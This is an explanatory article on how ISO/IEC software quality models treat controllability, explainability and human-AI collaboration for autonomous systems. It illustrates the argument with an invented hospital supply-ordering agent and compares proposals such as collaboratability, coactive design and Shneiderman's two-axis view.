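# Quality attributes for autonomous systems under human control: controllability, explainability and collaboration

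## Usability, quality models and systems that act on their own

Software engineers judge a system by its quality attributes, which are properties such as reliability, security or ease of use that they can specify before they build the system and check once it runs. Many of these attributes date from a time when software acted only on a person's command. Now a program that manages stock or answers customers' letters may take its own steps toward a goal, but a person still has to understand it, direct it and stop it when it goes wrong.

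Researchers and standards bodies have proposed new quality attributes for systems that act on their own. Controllability is whether a person can intervene in what the system does, explainability is whether she can understand why it did it, and collaboration effectiveness is how well the person and the system work together. There is disagreement about whether these attributes belong inside usability, beside it, or under safety. Their placement matters because evaluators work from the list of attributes in a quality model, and a property missing from that list can easily go untested.

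### How a quality model works

A quality model is a tree of characteristics to evaluate in a system. A good example is found in SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), a series of standards that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly. Each broad characteristic splits into sub-characteristics, and each sub-characteristic has one or more quality measures, which are formulas that assign it a number.

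Kuwajima and Ishikawa (2019), in *Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, follow one branch from top to bottom. It starts at product quality and runs through the characteristic "reliability" and the sub-characteristic "maturity" to a measure, the mean time between failures. Reliability is the capability of a product to perform its functions for a stated period, under stated conditions, without interruption or failure. Maturity narrows this to freedom from faults in normal operation, and since 2023 the standards have used the plainer name "faultlessness". The measure is a simple division:

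mean time between failures = operation time ÷ number of failures in that time

A program that runs for 1,200 hours and fails three times has a mean time between failures of 400 hours. ISO/IEC 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2016) lists the formulas for such measures but sets no pass marks, because the right value depends on the kind of product and what its users need. A mean time that would be too short for an infusion pump could be acceptable for a word processor.

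ISO/IEC 25010 (ISO/IEC, 2011) sets out separate quality models for a product and for its use. Product quality covers properties of the software and the computer system, grouped under eight characteristics such as reliability. Quality in use covers the outcome when people use the product in a particular context. *In use qualities from ISO/IEC 25010*, a short summary of the standard, lists the five characteristics of quality in use as effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage. ISO/IEC (2023) later moved quality in use into its own standard, ISO/IEC 25019, regrouped it under three characteristics, and extended it to include effects on organizations and society as well as on the direct user.

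The draft of a new ISO/IEC 25023 (ISO/IEC, 2026) connects the two trees by treating sound internal properties as a prerequisite for the right behaviour, and the right behaviour as a prerequisite for quality in use. But meeting these prerequisites does not guarantee quality in use. An engineer can confirm in a laboratory that a stop button works, which is a matter of product quality, but quality in use also depends on whether a tired supervisor presses it in time.

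### Two senses of usability

By 2011 the word "usability" had a place on both sides of that line, with a different meaning on each.

The first meaning comes from ergonomics, the study of how people and systems work together. ISO 9241-11 (ISO, 1998) defined usability as the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals "with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction in a specified context of use". Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach the goals. If the goal is to copy a two-page document, an evaluator can measure accuracy by counting spelling mistakes, and completeness by dividing the number of words transcribed by the number in the original. Efficiency is effectiveness relative to the resources used. Human efficiency, for instance, is effectiveness divided by human effort. Satisfaction is freedom from discomfort together with a positive attitude to the product,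 and evaluators usually measure it with rating scales.

Usability in this sense is a result that depends only partly on the product. Better lighting or more training can raise it without any change to the software. The second edition (ISO, 2018) kept the definition, extended it from products to systems and services, and added that usability is "not an attribute of a product".

ISO/IEC 25010:2011 treated usability as one of eight characteristics of product quality. Its six sub-characteristics were how easily users recognize that the product suits their needs, learn it and operate it, how well it protects them from their own errors, how pleasing its interface is, and how accessible it is. In *What Is the Difference between Usability in ISO 25000 and ISO/IEC 9241-11?*, Fukuzumi, Geis and Earthy (2022) pointed out that the standard contradicted itself. It defined usability through effectiveness,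 efficiency and satisfaction, but listed all three under quality in use instead of among usability's sub-characteristics. They asked for a new name for the product characteristic, and ISO/IEC (2023) renamed it "interaction capability" in the second edition of ISO/IEC 25010. Since then, "usability" on its own has referred to the outcome of use, and the older product sense needs a label.

The difference between product and outcome matters when an evaluator asks whether a person is in control of a system. She can check the product for a stop control that is visible and easy to operate, but to assess the outcome she has to look for unwanted actions that somebody actually stopped.

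### When the system moves first

The first edition of ISO 9241-11 was a standard for office work with visual display terminals. Its examples are a telephone sales clerk recording orders, a typist reproducing a document and someone printing copies of a report. In each case the person starts the action and is there to see the machine respond. Nobody had to ask whether the user was paying attention, because the machine did nothing until she acted.

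A proactive autonomous system starts and carries out actions toward a goal without a command for each one. Kuwajima and Ishikawa write that people now expect such systems to "run proactively but still under control and understanding". The system must meet both expectations at once, but they are in tension because the person does not choose the system's unprompted actions at the moment they happen.

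On a hypothetical hospital ward, a software agent orders gloves, dressings, syringes and other supplies, and one clerk supervises it. Scanners on the shelves report the stock, and the agent estimates what the ward will need and sends orders to a supplier at any hour. A screen shows the clerk every order and its status. She can cancel an order until the supplier dispatches it, and she can pause the agent.

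Before the agent arrived, she counted the boxes, typed the order, read it over and sent it. She might make a mistake, but she knew that an order existed and why. Now the agent may send an order while she is at lunch, at home or busy with something else, so she first has to notice it. Then she has to make sense of it. An order for forty boxes of gloves could be the result of a faulty scanner or a sensible response to an outbreak on the ward, and it looks the same either way. If the order is wrong, she has to correct it before a deadline set by the supplier's delivery schedule. Ordinary office software can be judged by how long the user takes, but for a supervisor that time has to be compared with how long she has.

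The vocabulary of usability can partly cover her situation. ISO counted people who only use a system's output as users. In 2018 it defined use error to include a lack of action as well as a wrong action, and added that users may be unaware that an error has occurred. A clerk who sleeps through a bad order could therefore commit a use error. But a malfunction of the system itself is not a use error, and avoiding harm is an outcome of use separate from usability. The measures that evaluators usually collect are harder to apply to her situation.

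### Good scores without control

Suppose the agent places 400 orders in one month. On four nights in a row, a broken scanner reports that the glove shelf is empty, and the agent orders gloves each time. The supplier dispatches orders at six in the morning, and the clerk starts work at eight. She cancels no orders that month. The ward and the figures in the table are invented.

| Measure | How to work it out | The ward's month |
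|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | Orders that met the ward's needs ÷ orders attempted | 396 ÷ 400 = 0.99 |
| Time on task | Clerk's minutes per order | 0.5, down from 6 by hand |
| Satisfaction | Clerk's rating out of 5 | 4.6 |
| Undo capability | Tasks with an undo or confirmation step ÷ tasks that would benefit from one | 1 ÷ 1 = 1.0 |
| Wrong orders stopped in time | Wrong orders cancelled before dispatch ÷ wrong orders | 0 ÷ 4 = 0 |

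A manager who saw only the first four rows would be pleased. Task completion, a standard measure of effectiveness, gives every task the same weight, so four failures out of 400 lower the score only to 0.99. This does little harm if the failed tasks involved gloves, but if they involved a drug that spoils in a week, the loss could be serious and the score would be the same.

Efficiency is even more misleading, because it improves when the clerk pays less attention. Her monthly effort has dropped from 40 hours to 3 hours 20 minutes while completion has barely changed, so effectiveness divided by effort has risen about twelvefold. If she looked at the screen half as often, the ratio would double again, since nothing she did that month changed any order. Her satisfaction rating can also stay high, because the agent has relieved her of a dull job and some surplus gloves in the corridor are a minor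 nuisance by comparison.

The fourth row, undo capability, comes from the product side and fails for a different reason. It is one of the measures of operability, the sub-characteristic that covers how easy a product is to operate and control, so control was never wholly absent from the SQuaRE tree. However, the formula counts whether an undo function exists, not whether the user can reach it in time. The clerk's cancel button works, but the chance to use it ends two hours before she arrives. Monitoring capability, another operability measure, has the same weakness, because it gives the share of functions whose state a user could watch, whether or not anyone is watching. Both measures are optional in the 2026 draft, where ISO/IEC recommends a baseline of generic measures and leaves these two among the specific ones that evaluators choose if they find them relevant.

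A month without a broken scanner would be even less informative. All 400 orders would be right and the first four rows would look excellent, but the last would be zero divided by zero. Control shows only when something goes wrong, so watching a system in normal use may reveal almost nothing about it. ISO warned more generally in 1998 that measurements over short periods can miss infrequent events that have a large effect on usability. When an agent is right 99 per cent of the time, its supervisor is there to handle those infrequent events.

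The ergonomic definition can still be useful for autonomous systems. It requires evaluators to state a goal, which could be "cancel every wrong order before dispatch". Effectiveness would then measure control directly, and the ward would score zero. But evaluators would first have to think of that goal, then arrange for enough wrong orders to test it.

### What is in dispute

Three questions arise on the ward and throughout this subject: whether the clerk can stop the agent in time, whether she can tell why it ordered what it did, and whether the two do better together than either would alone.

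A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the others. The clerk could stop every bad order by leaving the agent on pause, but then she would be back to counting boxes. She could receive a flawless account of the glove orders at eight in the morning, after the van had left. In the invented month, the clerk and the agent did no better together than the agent would have done alone. It would also have got 396 orders right without her, so her supervision took 3 hours 20 minutes and did not improve the result. In a different month, with a scanner that failed at noon, they might have done better together.

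A quality model could address these questions in three ways. Kuwajima and Ishikawa would extend usability, in its older product sense, into a broader characteristic called collaboratability, which includes controllability, explainability and collaboration effectiveness. A more conservative approach keeps usability and adds user control and transparency to the model, where transparency means communicating appropriate information about the system. Safety engineers' concerns suggest placing control among the properties that prevent harm, where the test is whether someone can intervene before the harm occurs.

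## The case for replacing usability with collaboratability

In April 2019 an independent expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*. The guidelines contain seven requirements, including transparency, accountability, and human agency and oversight. Each is divided into sub-requirements, which come with checklists of questions for developers. Kuwajima and Ishikawa worked through the questions and looked for a place in SQuaRE for every sub-requirement. They proposed collaboratability because a group of questions about people and autonomous systems did not fit easily within the existing idea of usability.

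### From a checklist to a new characteristic

Questions about users with disabilities were easy to place because SQuaRE already had a sub-characteristic for accessibility. Kuwajima and Ishikawa set aside questions about an organization's conduct, such as its insurance policy, because SQuaRE is for evaluating systems. They treated traceability and auditability as requirements for the evidence behind an evaluation, so they didn't add a branch for either. The table shows where they put the sub-requirements that matter most for human control, with two others for comparison.

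| Sub-requirement | Subject of its questions | Product quality | Quality in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | Harm to rights, interference with people's decisions, notice that an agent is not human | Usability becomes collaboratability | New: risk to human autonomy |
| Human agency | Overconfidence in the system | Same | Same |
| Human oversight | Appropriate control by people | Same | Same |
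| Explainability | Whether users understand decisions and outcomes | Same | Same |
| Communication | Clarity for the audience, feedback, psychological effects | Same | Same |
| Unfair bias avoidance | Unfair bias and the diversity of users | No change | New: risk from unfair bias |
| Fallback plan and general safety | Fallback plans and safety risks | Already under reliability and security | Already under freedom from risk |

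The first five rows each lead to two changes because SQuaRE has separate trees for the product and for its use. In the tree for use, freedom from risk already had sub-characteristics for economic, environmental, and health and safety risks, so adding one for risk to human autonomy (Extension B1) was a small change.

The product side needed a larger change. Usability was the closest match, and Extension B2 would replace it by renaming it collaboratability and widening it to include controllability, explainability and collaboration effectiveness. The existing sub-characteristics would stay, so a system that is hard to learn would still score badly for that.

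### What a command used to guarantee

Kuwajima and Ishikawa defend the change only by saying that people expect to stay in control of proactive systems and to understand them. The argument for the change is stronger than this short defence suggests.

When the ward clerk typed her own orders, she had control and understanding because she gave each command herself. Evaluators could take both for granted and focus on whether the screen was easy to learn and the form quick to fill in.

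When an agent orders gloves at night, the user no longer gives the command that guaranteed they controlled and understood the order. The designer has to provide control and understanding some other way, perhaps with a delay before dispatch, an alert or a note of the agent's reasons. These features are as much a part of operating the agent as the order form was of operating the old software, so it makes sense to evaluate them in the same branch of the quality model, at the same stage of development and with the same users.

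The new name could also change what developers build. As the hypothetical month on the ward showed, a company can deliver the "usability" it promises with a clear screen and a satisfied clerk. It would be harder to claim "collaboratability" for an agent whose cancel button stops working two hours before the clerk arrives.

Another reason to keep the three new sub-characteristics together is that a designer can improve one in a way that makes another worse. For example, when the clerk leaves the agent on pause, she gains control but loses its help. An evaluator who examines all three at once is more likely to notice such trade-offs.

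### Three names without definitions

Kuwajima and Ishikawa name the three sub-characteristics but do not define them or offer measures for them. This is a serious gap in a framework where each sub-characteristic is supposed to be measured with a formula. Controllability on the ward could mean undo capability, which scored 1.0, or the share of wrong orders stopped in time, which was zero. Two evaluators could therefore both follow Extension B2 and reach opposite verdicts on the same agent.

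It is also unclear how the new sub-characteristics differ from the existing ones. Controllability overlaps with operability. Elsewhere in the paper, Kuwajima and Ishikawa recommend extending operability's measure of monitoring capability with explainable AI, techniques that show why a machine-learning model produced its output. An explanation of the glove order might therefore count towards operability, explainability or both. In 2019, the two researchers considered these techniques too immature to recommend any in particular.

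The proposal also has no obvious place for overconfidence, one of the concerns that led to it and a subject of the guidelines' questions about human agency. A clerk with a working stop button and a clear explanation may still trust the agent too much to look at either. The proposal puts collaboration effectiveness under product quality, although it depends on the clerk's skill and working hours as well as on the software.

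Another of the paper's proposals would fix part of the problem without adding a new characteristic. Machine-learning systems do not have neatly separate functions to count, so Kuwajima and Ishikawa suggest splitting the data into meaningful groups and scoring each one. A pedestrian detector, for example, would get separate scores for different types of pedestrian and different weather. On the ward, the overall completion rate of 396 out of 400 would be split into 396 out of 396 for orders based on working scanners and 0 out of 4 for orders based on the broken one. The manager would now see the failure, but the scores would still measure only the agent's accuracy, not whether the clerk could have intervened.

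Kuwajima and Ishikawa called the work preliminary and meant it to help practitioners who could not wait for updated standards. ISO/IEC later chose the name "interaction capability" rather than "collaboratability". For AI systems, it added six sub-characteristics to the existing product model, according to arc42's summary of the standard, *ISO/IEC 25059*.

Few people, if any, seem to have adopted the word "collaboratability", but the concerns behind it appear in other work. TMAP's *Machine Intelligence quality characteristics*, part of a software-testing method, includes working in a team with people. *From Human Teams to Hybrid Intelligence Teams* uses a study of 50 researchers to build a quality model with seven attributes, but its subject is the whole team of people and machines. *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveys 179 students on how important they consider various aspects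 of human-AI collaboration, and groups these aspects under explainability and controllability. This grouping is close to Kuwajima and Ishikawa's, but a survey of what students consider important cannot provide the missing measures.

### Automation as a team player

Researchers on human-machine teams had made a similar, more detailed argument years earlier. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers must build in, from the start, ways for users to see what an automated agent is doing and will do next, and to redirect it when they recognize a need to intervene.

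Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, began with how people coordinate with each other. They found that people must agree to work together, be able to predict one another, be able to direct one another, and maintain common ground, meaning the knowledge and assumptions they share. The agreement, which they call the Basic Compact, is often unspoken and obliges anyone who drops out of the joint work to tell the others. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may switch on the emergency blinkers to warn other drivers that the car will no longer behave as they expect.

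The ten challenges extend these requirements to machines. An agent should keep to such a compact, maintain a model of what its teammates are doing, and be predictable and directable. It should make its status and intentions obvious and interpret others' signals. It should also be able to negotiate goals, make plans that can be revised, help direct people's attention, and keep the effort of coordination low.

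Their best example of what goes wrong otherwise comes from aviation. When ice forms on a wing and makes the lift uneven, automation can compensate without the crew noticing. The crew may find out only when the automation is near the limit of what it can correct, and then they have to take over late and unprepared. A stop button would not help, because nobody would know there was a reason to press it. The usual remedy is an alarm that sounds when a value crosses a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues point out that such alarms tend to sound too early or too late.

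Their list usefully adds attention and predictability to the three parts of collaboratability. The clerk must be attentive before either control or explanation can help her. Predictability can decrease when developers make an agent more capable. If the supply agent learned the clerk's habits and started ordering early before her holidays, it might serve the ward better, but she would find it harder to tell a sensible early order from a mistake.

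Klein and colleagues did not think any automation of 2004, or any then foreseen, could fully enter into the compact people make with each other. They imagined that agents might one day join a team the way a young child or a novice can. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman rejects the idea of agents as teammates, but the practical demands do not depend on it. For example, a pilot needs to know about the ice whether she considers the autopilot a colleague or a tool.

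### Working out who depends on whom

"Be directable" is still too vague for an engineer to build. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for turning such demands into specific requirements. The method starts from capacity, which is everything a person or machine needs to do an activity competently alone, including knowledge, skills and resources. A party that lacks part of that capacity is dependent. Interdependence is the set of complementary relationships through which the parties manage these dependencies in their joint work. These relationships are "hard" if the task is impossible without them and "soft" if they only make the work more efficient or reliable.

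To support these relationships, a design has to provide three things:

- Observability: each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and of what the other knows about the task and its surroundings.
- Predictability: each party's actions are predictable enough for the other to rely on when planning.
- Directability: each party can influence what the other does, through anything from a command to a warning.

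The designer fills in an interdependence analysis table to find out how much of each the system needs. She breaks the task into steps, lists the capacities each step requires, and decides who could perform it and who could help. Then she gives each party a colour. For the performer, green means able to do it, yellow means less than perfectly reliable, orange means some capacity but not enough, and red means no capacity. For the helper, green means help could make the work more efficient, yellow means help could make it more reliable, orange means the performer cannot manage without help, and red means no help is possible.

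The illustrative ratings below cover the step in which the agent responds to a report that the ward's glove shelf is empty. The clerk has two columns because her ability to help depends on the time of day.

| Capacity needed | Agent performs | Clerk helps, on shift | Clerk helps, off shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the boxes | Yellow: scanners sometimes fail | Yellow: she can look at the shelf | Red: she is at home |
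| Judge whether the count is plausible | Yellow: a fault can resemble an outbreak | Yellow: she knows what is happening on the ward | Red: nobody has asked her |
| Send the order | Green | Red: she has nothing to add | Red |

The first two rows show a soft relationship that could make the agent more reliable but exists only during the day. If the designer decides to support it, there are three requirements. The clerk needs to see the scanner's reading alongside recent deliveries and normal use, because she can't learn the state of the shelf from an order's status (observability). When she reports that the scanner is broken, her report has to cancel the order and stop the agent from using that scanner until someone repairs it (directability). She also needs to be able to rely on the agent to consult her in doubtful cases, at a time when she can answer (predictability).

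The agent could meet these requirements by holding any order that repeats one from the night before and asking her about it at eight. In the invented month, the first wrong order would still go out, but the agent would hold the second. The clerk would then look at the full shelf and report the fault, preventing the third and fourth. The ward would receive one surplus delivery instead of four, and she would have stopped one of two wrong orders instead of none of four. But in a real outbreak, a necessary second order would miss the six o'clock dispatch.

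The remedy also creates a new dependency, because the agent now has to wait for someone to answer. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a guide dog, which helps a blind person find the way, but the person then has to control where the dog goes. They therefore repeat the analysis after each change to the design. On the ward, the next analysis would have to cover what happens on the clerk's days off.

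Coactive design supports part of the case for collaboratability. Directability is close to controllability, and observability and predictability overlap with explainability. The method derives all three from a single analysis, which is a good reason to evaluate them together. But it gives less support for treating them as fixed properties of a product. Johnson and colleagues advise designers to provide enough of each for the relationships they have chosen to support, and warn that too much information can be as bad as too little. The right amount for gloves may be wrong for a drug that spoils in a week. The requirements also apply to the human, so part of the analysis covers what the clerk must make visible to the agent, such as when she is on shift.

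Johnson and colleagues tested the method in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Twenty-six teams qualified to guide a simulated humanoid robot through disaster-response tasks such as attaching a hose to a spigot. The team that used coactive design came first with 52 points, and the runner-up had 39.

The team's experience with scripts, which are recorded sequences of robot actions, is more informative than the ranking. At first they played back a whole script to grasp and lift the hose. These attempts kept failing because neither the robot nor the operator could check the grip during playback. They then let the operator step through the script and see each action in advance, but after any failure they still had to abandon the script and record a new one. The version that worked also let the operator change, repeat or skip an action. In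 the five hose runs of the contest, the team used 50 scripts, and half of them needed some intervention. Eight scripts failed, and the team recovered from all eight failures.

Removing rarely used controls to simplify the screen can remove an essential one. The operators gave 99 per cent of their arm commands through a convenient virtual arm. The other 1 per cent required direct control of individual joints, and without that control the team would have failed three of the five runs.

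The contest does not prove that the method caused the victory, because the teams differed in much more than their approach to design. The contest's operators also watched the robot throughout runs of at most 30 minutes, whereas the ward's clerk has other work and does not have to act on most of the agent's orders.

### What people in manufacturing asked for

If usability no longer suits autonomous systems, we might expect the people who will work with them to give it little weight. *Quality Characteristics of a Software Platform for Human-AI Teaming in Smart Manufacturing* (Haindl, Hoch and colleagues, 2022) offers some evidence on this from interviews with 14 people about a planned platform. The platform would support machine operators by, for example, spotting faulty plastic parts or predicting when a process was about to go wrong. Four of the interviewees were machine operators, three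 were production line managers, and the rest were data scientists, software scientists and data protection officers.

Each person divided 100 points among 11 qualities according to their importance for human-AI teaming. Eight were the product characteristics of ISO/IEC 25010:2011, including usability as that older standard defines it for products. The other three were trustworthiness, explicability (close to explainability) and auditability. An even split would have given each quality about 9.1 points.

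Trustworthiness came first with an average of 16.4 points, followed by functional suitability with 11.4, reliability with 10.9, security with 10.8, usability with 9.8 and explicability with 8.1. Priorities varied widely by role. The machine operators gave trustworthiness 25 points and put usability second with 10, while the software scientists cared most about performance efficiency and maintainability.

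The interviewees still valued usability and rated it slightly above explicability. With so few interviews, the small differences mean little, and nobody had yet used the platform. When someone concentrated only on the AI-related qualities, the interviewers also pointed out that this might undervalue the others, which could have shifted some points.

A larger problem is that the list included neither controllability nor collaboration, so interviewees could not give points to either. Some of the score for trustworthiness may reflect a wish for control, but the interviews cannot show whether it does. Control was part of the project's plan. In a later chapter on the project, *Multi-Stakeholder Perspective on Human-AI Collaboration in Industry 5.0*, Hoch, Martinez-Gil and colleagues (2024) write that the operator should be able to overrule and correct the system, for example by marking a defect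 it has misclassified.

Haindl and colleagues also derived measures from what the interviewees regarded as success. For machine operators, these include the time between detecting a production failure and notifying someone, the accuracy of fault predictions, the scrap rate and the operator's idle time. The notification time would be valuable on the ward, where no alert reached the clerk. But none of the measures records whether an operator who receives a warning corrects the fault in time.

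## The case for keeping usability and adding control and transparency

The committees that write the SQuaRE standards chose a more conservative approach than collaboratability. The general software committee renamed the product characteristic "usability" more accurately, and the AI committee added control and transparency to the model for AI systems. Learnability, operability and most of the other older sub-characteristics stayed, so evaluators could keep most of their existing measures.

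### What the new name repairs

Others had also used "usability" in the older product sense. Fukuzumi and colleagues cite Jakob Nielsen, who in 1993 defined usability by how easy a system is to learn and remember, how efficient and pleasant it is to use, and how few errors people make with it. They feared that the double meaning would weaken confidence in ISO/IEC 25010 and ISO 9241-11, because many people rely on both standards.

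The new name reflects where the sub-characteristics came from. In *Issues of usability for software quality standards (SQuaRE) and new proposal*, Fukuzumi (2023) traced many of them to the interaction principles in ISO 9241-110, an ergonomics standard, and concluded that a term about interaction would describe them better than "usability".

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 25010 defines interaction capability as the degree to which specified users can exchange information with a product through its user interface to complete the intended task. A note calls it "a prerequisite for usability". Usability is now a sub-characteristic of quality in use. ISO/IEC 25019:2023 lists it under the characteristic "beneficialness", alongside the characteristics "freedom from risk" and "acceptability".

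This need not be a demotion. Fukuzumi points out that usability concerns only the direct user, whereas the revised model has a wider scope. On the ward, usability covers the clerk who supervises the agent. The agent also affects a nurse who finds the dressing shelf empty, although she may never see its screen.

The repair has practical value. Suppose the company that sells the agent tests the order screen with ten clerks, and all of them find the cancel button within seconds. Under the 2011 model, the company could report good usability, and the hospital might take this to mean that clerks actually cancel wrong orders. Under the 2023 standards, the test supports only a claim about interaction capability. To claim good usability, the company would have to state the users, the goal and the circumstances, including the fact that orders go out before the clerk arrives.

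But renaming usability "interaction capability" does not address the gap that Kuwajima and Ishikawa noticed. Interaction capability concerns the exchange of information between a user and a system, and no information is exchanged when the agent orders gloves at three in the morning. An evaluator could rate every on-screen exchange excellent and never consider the orders the agent placed without consulting the user.

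### Two additions for AI systems

ISO/IEC 25059 goes further, though only for AI systems. Its first edition (ISO/IEC, 2023) added user controllability, which is how far a user can intervene in the system's behaviour appropriately and in time. The stated reason is that nobody can completely rule out unexpected behaviour, which can have bad consequences. Kuwajima and Ishikawa had named controllability without defining it, so the definition alone is progress. It also includes timing, which is missing from the formula for undo capability.

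The other addition is transparency, the degree to which appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned. That information can include the system's functions, models, training data, benchmark results and logs. ISO/IEC placed transparency under usability in the product quality model and under satisfaction in the quality-in-use model. It also added a related attribute, intervenability, under security, which concerns intervening to prevent harm.

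The first edition, published in June 2023, put both additions under "usability" because it built on the 2011 product model. Five months later, the product model no longer used that name. The European standards bodies still adopted the text unchanged as CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 25059:2024* (2024), which national bodies from Austria to the United Kingdom have to implement.

A second edition will make the names consistent again. Its draft, which circulates in Europe as CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*, was voted on from December 2025 to March 2026. In June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed it at the close of voting, although arc42 already refers to a final draft. CEN gives July 2027 as the publication date. The text that went to the vote still needed some editing. For example, a note about social sustainability appears under the definition of "control" but belongs to a different entry.

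The table shows where an evaluator would look for the properties at issue on the ward.

| Property | ISO/IEC 25010:2023 (all software) | ISO/IEC 25059:2023 (AI systems) | Draft second edition (AI systems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control by the user | Operability, under interaction capability | User controllability, under usability | User controllability, under interaction capability |
| Information about the system | Self-descriptiveness, under interaction capability | Transparency, under usability and satisfaction | Transparency, under interaction capability and again in quality in use |
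| Explainability | No entry | Only in a note on societal and ethical risk | Only in a note on societal and ethical risk |
| Collaboration | No entry | No entry | No entry |

The note that mentions explainability also lists human control of technology, privacy, labour practices and several other concerns, and nobody could derive a test from it. Natale (2022), in *Extensions of ISO/IEC 25000 Quality Models to the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes the omission to the same working group's effort to define explainability in a separate standard, so the committee had not decided that explainability was unimportant. However, an evaluator who works from the product table will find transparency there and may stop looking. The company could score well on transparency by publishing the agent's training data, its benchmark results and a complete log, while the clerk still did not know why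 the agent had requested forty boxes of gloves.

Neither edition includes collaboration. The best defence of this omission is that usability, in its new place, already covers what a user achieves with a system. If the clerk and the agent together keep the shelves full, their effectiveness is high. But the definition of usability doesn't require evaluators to compare this result with what the agent would achieve alone, so they could miss that the clerk's supervision changed nothing in the hypothetical month.

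The draft also leaves some doubt about who must be in control. Its definition of user controllability refers to a user, but the explanatory clause refers to a "controller", which can be an authorized person or "another external agent". Suppose the supplier installs a program that checks incoming orders and can pause the ward's agent. An evaluator who followed the explanation could give the agent a high score for user controllability, even though the clerk had gained no control over it. If the committee wants to measure human control, it should use "user" in both places.

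### How to test the additions

ISO/IEC TS 25058 (2024) is a technical specification that gives guidance on evaluating AI systems. It sets no exact measurements or thresholds because these vary between systems. It refers evaluators to the formulas in ISO/IEC 25023 for operability and most of the older sub-characteristics. User controllability is too new to have a formula there, so TS 25058 lists what a test can check and refers to ISO/IEC TS 8200, a separate specification on controllability, for the details.

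The evaluator needs a running system with its controls in place, and tools to issue instructions and record the system's responses. The table lists the four checks, each with an example test for the ward.

| Check | What it covers | A test on the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The system obeys a correct instruction and stays as it is after an incorrect one | Cancel a waiting order, then try to cancel one that has already left |
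| Duration | How long the control process takes, as a whole or in part | Time the agent from the click on "pause" until it stops ordering |
| Reliability | Whether the control works consistently, even during faults | Cut the network connection while the clerk is cancelling an order |
| Number of operations | Everything the person in control has to do | Count the steps from logging in to a cancelled order |

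These checks are a clear improvement on undo capability. A tester who cut the network might find that the "pause" button turns grey while the agent keeps placing orders, a problem that counting buttons would not reveal.

Even so, the ward's agent could pass all four checks at ten in the morning. Cancelling an order might take two seconds and three clicks and work every time. But the delay that matters occurs before the control process begins, while an order waits for somebody to notice it. An evaluator could compare the two seconds with the time left before dispatch and ask when the clerk first sees the order, but the four checks require neither.

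The guidance on transparency is looser. ISO/IEC tells organizations to present information openly and understandably, name an owner accountable for the system, and communicate its risks and the limits of its inputs. A hospital could turn this into a checklist, but ISO/IEC defines transparency as a degree, and the recommendations include no method for determining that degree.

ISO/IEC may still supply the missing measures. It is preparing a replacement for TS 25058 that is to include quality measures for the AI models. A working group had prepared a draft by June 2026, but the project was still at an early stage. For now, the conservative approach defines user controllability and includes some sensible tests for it, but it has no agreed way to turn the results into a score.

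### Control as an old principle of ergonomics

Ergonomists have a further reason to think that a new characteristic is unnecessary, because ISO has treated controllability as a principle of good interaction since 1996. It was one of the dialogue principles in ISO 9241-10, published that year, and it is one of the seven interaction principles in the 2020 edition of that standard's successor, ISO 9241-110. A system is controllable in this sense if the user can decide the pace and order of the interaction, interrupt it and take back a step. In a note on operability, ISO/IEC links that sub-characteristic to the same principle. Engineers could therefore take the existing principle more seriously instead of adding a characteristic.

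On a generous reading, the ward's design already violates the principle, because the clerk doesn't set the pace if an order leaves two hours before she can see it. A designer who had applied the principle to everything the agent does, not only to its screen, would have changed the dispatch time or made the agent ask for her approval first.

However, the principle was written for dialogues, and designers could reasonably apply it only to dialogues. In these, the machine waits for the person's next step. The clerk fully controls the pace of the order screen because it changes only when she clicks, but the agent makes its purchases outside that dialogue.

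ISO/TR 9241-810, a 2020 technical report on the ergonomics of robotic, intelligent and autonomous systems, acknowledges that the traditional picture of a person using a tool is inadequate for such systems. It covers software agents that act without active input from the user, as well as systems built into a room or building that people may not know they are interacting with. The acknowledgement matters because it comes from the field that produced the tool-based standards. It supports extending the ergonomic principles to what a system does when nobody is using it, but it does not settle whether the result should still be called usability.

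### Two axes instead of one

Ben Shneiderman, who would keep treating autonomous systems as tools, thinks it is a mistake to assume that autonomy and human control conflict. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation, ranging from a person doing everything to a computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. On this scale, more automation always means less human control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman replaces the scale with separate axes for automation and human control, and argues that designers can aim high on both.

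The ward example can illustrate all four combinations of high and low control and automation. When the clerk typed her own orders, she had a great deal of control and almost no automation. A standing order for ten boxes every Monday, which only head office can change, would give her little of either. With the agent she has both, as long as she is at her desk and can cancel an order before it leaves. At night the automation is the same, but she has no control. Shneiderman is right at least that control and automation are separate axes, because the clerk's control can change while the software stays the same. A tester therefore cannot tell from the software alone how much control she has.

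It is harder to show that a designer can always raise both automation and control. One of Shneiderman's examples of high automation with high control is the digital camera, which adjusts focus and exposure automatically but leaves the choice of picture to the photographer. The camera is an easier case than the ward because it takes a picture only when someone presses the button, while the supply agent is useful because it acts without being prompted. If the clerk had to approve each of the 400 orders, she would regain control over all of them but lose much of the time the agent saves her.

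Shneiderman also wants designers to stop calling machines teammates and to think of them as powerful appliances or remotely operated devices. A machine can't take responsibility for an order, so calling it a teammate can obscure who is responsible for a mistake. The metaphor may also lead designers to imitate people when a machine could do something people can't. The supply agent, for example, could compare glove use on every ward in the hospital at once.

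The teaming school replies that better tools increase the need for teamwork. In *No AI Is an Island* (2019), Matthew Johnson, who led the work on coactive design, and Alonso Vera argue that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs the skills to work with people. A program that reorders gloves whenever the count falls below twenty needs few such skills, but an agent that weighs the season, the staffing and the number of patients has to help the clerk follow its reasoning. Shneiderman's objection about responsibility does not refute this argument.

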